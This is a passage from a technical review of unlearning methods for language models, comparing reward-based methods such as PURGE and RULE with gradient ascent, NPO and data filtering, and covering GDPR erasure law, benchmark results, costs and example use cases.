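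Zaradoukas and colleagues write that the EU AI Act also requires mechanisms to delete specific data on demand. But the Act has no general right to erasure like the one in Article 17 of the GDPR, so the GDPR is the more relevant law here.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024 on AI models in December 2024. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. It counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to get the data.

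A reward on answers addresses only whether the model says the targeted content, and does so only in part. A model that reveals an address in 2 percent of its answers would usually pass a test that samples one answer, but anyone could obtain the address by asking repeatedly. Results from probes and relearning provide evidence about whether the content remains in the model, which matters especially for models that people can download.

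The opinion mentions unlearning techniques as something developers might evaluate when people report that a model reproduces their data. It doesn't say that suppressing answers satisfies an erasure request under Article 17, and it leaves the assessment of particular models to national authorities. If a developer trained a model on unlawfully processed data, those authorities can order measures up to erasing the model. So a developer who has only trained a model not to output the data can't assume that this satisfies an erasure request.

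### Leaving hazardous knowledge out of the training data

Even one determined person recovering hazardous knowledge could matter, which makes it more attractive to keep that knowledge out of the model from the start.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times the resistance of the existing post-training methods they were compared with. The filtered models showed no loss of unrelated abilities.

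These figures aren't directly comparable with the 75 steps in the MUSE-News experiment, because the models, texts and training settings differ. But we would expect this contrast if filtering leaves little knowledge to recover and suppression leaves much of it in place.

Filtering works only as well as the classifier that decides what to remove. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model's training data. This cut the model's above-chance performance on a test of such knowledge by about a third. A stricter filter would remove more of this information, but also more ordinary science.

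O'Brien and colleagues showed that a filtered model can also use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt or that it finds with a search tool. Such a model might still need a reward that teaches it to refuse, because it can summarise a dangerous document without having learned about the subject in training.

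## When is a reward a better tool than the alternatives?

The main alternatives to using a reward are methods that remove content from a finished model by training it on fixed texts, such as written refusals or passages that contain the target content. These methods don't sample answers from the model, so they can act on a passage that it would rarely produce by itself, but somebody has to supply the texts.

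### Losses that work on fixed texts

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training. If $y$ is a text that contains the target and $x$ is its prompt, *CiPO* (2026) gives the loss, which training minimises, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}=\mathbb{E}\,[\log\pi(y\mid x)]$$

This loss has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing a text's probability down long after the model has stopped producing it. Zhang and colleagues asked a Llama 3 model trained this way where Stephen King's family settled when he was 11. The model output "Antwort", German for "answer".

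Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the push fade as the text becomes less likely than it was under the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the push fades. SimNPO is a simpler version that doesn't need the reference model.

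Direct preference optimization (DPO) adds a preferred answer $y^+$, such as "I don't know", and trains the model to favour it over the target text. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Supervised refusal training uses only the refusal $y^+$, with the loss $-\mathbb{E}[\log\pi(y^+\mid x)]$. It lowers the probability of the targeted content only because probabilities must add up to 1. Developers can add a retain term to any of these losses, either ordinary training on text the model should remember or a KL penalty on that text.

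Gradient ascent, NPO and a reward can all make the same leaking answer less likely, but they differ in how strongly they push its probability down. If a reward gives −1 to that answer and 0 to everything else, training penalises the answer only when the model samples it, so the average push is proportional to the answer's probability. GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the push shrink more slowly. For NPO, the push relative to the start of training is $2\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$, where $\rho$ is the answer's current probability divided by its original one.

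| Answer's probability | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 | NPO, β = 10 | Reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Half the original | 1 | 0.97 | 0.002 | 0.5 |
| A thousandth of the original | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.001 |

*Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* (2026) uses a $\beta$ of 10, at which NPO almost stops lowering a text's probability once it has halved. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, NPO is much closer to gradient ascent, so results reported for "NPO" in two papers may come from quite different methods. A reward should do little further damage once the leaks stop, but for the same reason it can't do much about an answer the model hardly ever gives.

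### PURGE against its rivals on Phi-3-Mini

Zaradoukas and colleagues compared PURGE, which rewards answers that avoid a list of terms, with these methods by using each to remove knowledge of 20 people, one at a time. A better method scores lower on knowledge of the target person and higher on neighbour knowledge.

| Training | Target: blanks | Target: questions | Target: adversarial | Neighbour: blanks | Neighbour: questions |
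|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.483 | 0.523 | 0.601 | 0.498 | 0.538 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.467 | 0.488 | 0.584 | 0.489 | 0.539 |
| DPO | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.600 | 0.527 | 0.542 |
| Supervised refusal | 0.454 | 0.479 | 0.556 | 0.499 | 0.544 |
| NPO | 0.296 | 0.257 | 0.369 | 0.431 | 0.457 |
| PURGE | 0.428 | 0.422 | 0.481 | 0.513 | 0.525 |

NPO lowered the average forget score by 23 points, and PURGE lowered it by 9. But NPO also reduced neighbour knowledge by about 7 points, while PURGE did not reduce it on average. Unlike PURGE, NPO left general ability almost unchanged.

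The DPO row is weak evidence about training towards refusals, because the preferred texts in this experiment were false descriptions of each person. DPO removed none of the targeted content, and the model's trivia score fell from 0.383 to 0.256.

Zaradoukas and colleagues attribute NPO's advantage to its larger collection of texts, which they say is hard to acquire in practice. But they report collecting those texts by asking the model to write about each person, which anyone who has the model can do.

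PURGE may have kept more neighbour knowledge than NPO only because it removed less of the targeted content. When Zaradoukas and colleagues trained new models with the same binary reward for their study of graded rewards, the average forget score was 0.382 and the average neighbour score was 0.481, both about halfway between the first PURGE result (0.444 and 0.519) and NPO's (0.307 and 0.444). If this pattern continues, a PURGE model that forgot as much as the NPO model would also lose about as much neighbour knowledge.

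### RULE against its rivals on Llama 3

RULE rewards a model for refusing questions about the targeted content. Zhang and colleagues compared it with gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO on Llama 3 8B, using scores out of 100.

| Training | Target: blanks | Target: questions | Target: adversarial | Target: average | Neighbour: average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 85.6 | 70.3 | 74.7 | 76.9 | 87.6 |
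| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 64.6 | 68.5 | 68.4 | 79.8 |
| NPO | 46.6 | 39.0 | 35.3 | 40.3 | 75.1 |
| NPO with a KL retain term | 52.5 | 40.6 | 43.2 | 45.4 | 77.6 |
| SimNPO | 42.1 | 36.1 | 42.2 | 40.1 | 76.5 |
| RULE with GRPO | 28.0 | 16.8 | 38.3 | 27.7 | 73.7 |

On Llama 3, RULE removed more than NPO and retained slightly less, the opposite of PURGE's result on Phi-3-Mini. NPO performed similarly in both experiments. It cut the forget score by 43 percent on Phi-3-Mini and 48 percent on Llama 3, and neighbour knowledge by 14 percent on each. PURGE cut the forget score by 17 percent and RULE by 64 percent. So we can't predict whether a method will remove more or retain more than NPO just from the fact that it uses a reward.

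RULE's lead comes entirely from fill-in-the-blank and direct questions, the two formats it trains on. On adversarial prompts, NPO did slightly better (35.3 compared with 38.3 for RULE, where lower is better). RULE may mainly teach the model to refuse in familiar formats, so its lead may not mean that it removes more knowledge.

RULE's answers scored 99.6 for readability, while plain NPO's scored 39.9. The NPO model repeated "11 years old?" over and over when asked about King's family. Adding a KL retain term raised NPO's score to 92.1, however, so a reward isn't the only way to keep answers readable.

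### Is RULE "Pareto optimal"?

Zhang and colleagues claim that RULE's trade-off between forgetting and retention is Pareto optimal, meaning that no alternative is better on one measure without being worse on the other. They plot the two scores at successive points in training, discard points below a minimum retention score, and measure the area under each method's curve. RULE has the largest area at every minimum, from 0.4 to 0.7.

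An area summarises a whole training run, but a developer releases a single model, so the method with the largest area may not offer the best model at the retention the developer needs. The areas also don't fit the paper's table. According to the text, the areas for gradient ascent and SimNPO drop to zero once retention has to be at least 0.6, yet the table gives these methods final neighbour scores of 79.8 and 76.5.

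In the table, the GRPO version of RULE isn't Pareto optimal, because the version trained with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) did slightly better on both measures (27.4 and 73.9). The PPO version is Pareto optimal among the methods tested, but so are several rivals. Which method is best depends on how much neighbour knowledge a developer insists on keeping:

| Minimum neighbour score | Method that forgets most | Forget score |
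|---:|---|---:|
| 60 | RULE with Reinforce++ | 22.6 |
| 70 | RULE with PPO | 27.4 |
| 75 | SimNPO | 40.1 |
| 77 | SimNPO with a KL retain term | 41.5 |
| 79 | SimNPO with retain text | 47.0 |
| 81 | Gradient ascent with retain text | 68.8 |

The table has no margins of error, so we shouldn't read much into differences of a point or two. But it supports the claim that RULE offers the strongest forgetting to developers who can accept a neighbour score of about 74, which is narrower than the claim in the paper's title.

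The claim fits *Harry Potter* better. On MUSE-Books, without retain terms, the model's utility fell from 55.2 to 5.9 with NPO and to 0 with SimNPO. With retain terms, utility rose to 62 to 67, but the scores for facts from the books stayed between 23 and 46. RULE removed nearly all of these facts without reducing utility, although utility was about 9 points lower when Pang and colleagues reran it.

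### Why the comparisons may be unfair

The two experiments used different models and also gave the methods different material. On Llama 3, NPO trained on the full set of forget texts, while RULE used 12 percent as many forget tokens, plus boundary prompts amounting to 8 percent of the retain tokens. Using less data makes RULE's result more impressive, but its material was also closer in form to the test because it consisted of questions and sentences with blanks.

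Tuning could matter even more. Both papers trained NPO at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, and Zhang and colleagues took their settings from the RWKU paper. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) runs NPO on TOFU, the benchmark about invented authors, at 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, 75 times as high. The right rate depends on the model and the data, so both could be right. But researchers who tune their own method and run the others at standard settings will tend to find that their own performs best.

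Results on TOFU show how much the set-up matters. Its main forgetting measure is the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the data, so a higher value is better. Zaradoukas and colleagues report 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ for PURGE and 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for both NPO and SimNPO, so the test easily distinguishes all three from the model that never saw the data. On the truth ratio, another TOFU measure, NPO closed 41 percent of the gap to that model, SimNPO 19 percent and PURGE 6 percent.

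Pang and colleagues' TOFU results favour the reward, with RULE scoring 0.165 and no rival exceeding 0.007. However, they removed only two authors, with 40 questions in total, and a small test makes it harder to detect a difference. RULE's answers also shared far fewer words with the true answers (0.13) than did those of the model that never saw the data (0.41), because a refusal shares few words with any answer. If the goal is to match that model, RULE suppresses too much.

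Few of these comparisons are independent. Pang and colleagues' paper shares three authors with RULE's, and its RWKU table repeats the earlier scores for NPO and SimNPO exactly, so it isn't a second test of those methods. *What Should LLMs Forget*, from a different group, reports its own run of RULE. Compared with the published SimNPO scores, that run puts RULE 7.6 points ahead in forgetting, down from 12.4, and 4.6 points behind in retention, up from 2.8.

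In other work from 2026, Balbastre and colleagues compare rewards only with one another, and *Beyond Forgetting* compares only methods that don't use a reward. A fair test of rewards against the alternatives would use the same model and similar tuning effort for each method, then compare how much neighbour knowledge each one keeps at equal levels of forgetting.

### What the methods cost

PURGE needs much less text than gradient ascent, NPO or DPO, but only slightly less than supervised refusal training. It used roughly 13,500 tokens of forget data per person, compared with 298,067 for gradient ascent and NPO (about 22 times as many) and 615,585 for DPO.

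Zaradoukas and colleagues treat this as a saving in computation, but the count leaves out the answers that PURGE generates during training. If each of 1,500 steps produces one group of eight 50-token answers, PURGE generates 600,000 tokens. NPO processes about 894,000 tokens in three passes through its texts. On these assumptions, PURGE's advantage shrinks from a factor of 22 to about 1.5. Generating a token also takes longer than processing an existing one, because the model has to generate tokens one at a time.

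RULE takes about two GPU-hours per person on A100 chips. On four A800 chips, Pang and colleagues' RULE runs took 21.2 hours for RWKU, 6.8 for MUSE-Books and 1.8 for TOFU. The PURGE experiments took about 350 hours in total on one H200 chip, but Zaradoukas and colleagues don't break this total down by method. None of the three papers gives a training time for NPO on the same hardware, so we can't tell how much more training time a reward takes.

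Some early work presented unlearning as a replacement for rewards that takes less computing time. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2024) reports better alignment than RLHF in 2 percent of its computing time, using only examples of what the model shouldn't say. The method combines gradient ascent on harmful answers with training on random replies to the same prompts, and adds a term that preserves normal behaviour.

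Yao and colleagues' unlearning method needs only 2 percent of RLHF's computing time partly because it aims for a lower standard. They count a nonsensical string as a success if it isn't harmful, because they argue that harmful answers do far more damage than good answers can make up for. The 2 percent figure also doesn't apply to PURGE or RULE, which don't need the human ratings or learned reward model that account for much of RLHF's cost.

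### Removing many people at once

A company that offers a chatbot may receive thousands of removal requests, but RWKU tests the removal of each person separately, and Zaradoukas and colleagues leave batch removal to future work. The closest evidence from reward experiments involves small groups. HFRU removed three faces from one model, and ASRU removed up to 15 percent of a set of invented people, with uneven results.

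Word lists could wrongly flag more harmless answers as they grow. If each person's list wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers and the errors are independent, lists for 200 people would together flag about 18 percent. RULE has a different problem. Its boundary prompts require people whom the model may still discuss, so J.K. Rowling can't serve as the permitted author if she has also asked for removal.

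Training for each request in turn would take about 400 GPU-hours for 200 people at RULE's speed. Each run would start from the previous run's model, so losses of neighbour knowledge could build up, and later training might bring back knowledge of people that earlier runs had removed. A filter on the chatbot's answers avoids these side effects and makes it easy to add a name, but it has the same problem with false alarms and leaves the knowledge in the model.

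### Three cases

Suppose a chatbot keeps putting goblins in its metaphors. The developer should first look for a cause in the training, as OpenAI did, and remove it. If the habit persists, a reward is a good choice because only the chatbot's answers have to change, not its knowledge of goblins, and a program can easily detect the word. NPO would lower the probability of all the words in its example texts, including the harmless ones.

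The model might start mentioning trolls instead of goblins, so a judge should check for any irrelevant creature. If goblins are rare in ordinary answers, most groups of sampled answers will contain none and provide no training signal, so the developer should train mostly on requests for playful writing, where goblins are more common. The retain set should include questions about folklore.

When the data is about one person, the choice depends on what they want removed. If it is a phone number, the developer knows the exact string, so a method that acts on those tokens is more direct than a reward. A filter can block the number while the developer works on the model. If it is everything about a public figure, the developer must decide how much neighbour knowledge to give up. On the Llama 3 figures, RULE is the better choice if a score of 74 is acceptable, and SimNPO is better if the score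 has to be at least 75. Trying both would be sensible, with a comparison on adversarial prompts, where RULE's advantage over NPO disappeared. If the person has made a legal request for erasure, the developer will also need evidence about what remains inside the model, whichever method they use.

A hazardous field, such as the biology of dangerous viruses, is too broad to cover with a list of terms, and some people will work hard to recover the knowledge. If the developer plans to publish the parameters, filtering the training data is the best option. For an existing model that stays on a company's servers, NPO can lower scores on tests of hazardous knowledge with a modest loss of general performance. In *Beyond Forgetting*, NPO and SimNPO reduced scores on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, by roughly 1 to 2.5 percent, compared with 3.5 to 4 percent for DPO and 4 to 6 percent for gradient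 ascent. But a little further training can bring back much of what NPO suppresses, so the company would also need to control who can train the model.

A judge-based reward would still be useful here, because it can teach the model to explain how vaccines work without giving laboratory instructions for a virus. The developer could also combine the two approaches. *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents* includes a baseline that applies NPO to the unwanted behaviour and a GRPO reward to other tasks, and gives the two losses equal weight:

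$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\text{forget set})+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GRPO}}(\text{other tasks})$$

For the hazardous field, NPO would train on the dangerous texts, and the reward would train the model to keep answering questions about ordinary biology.
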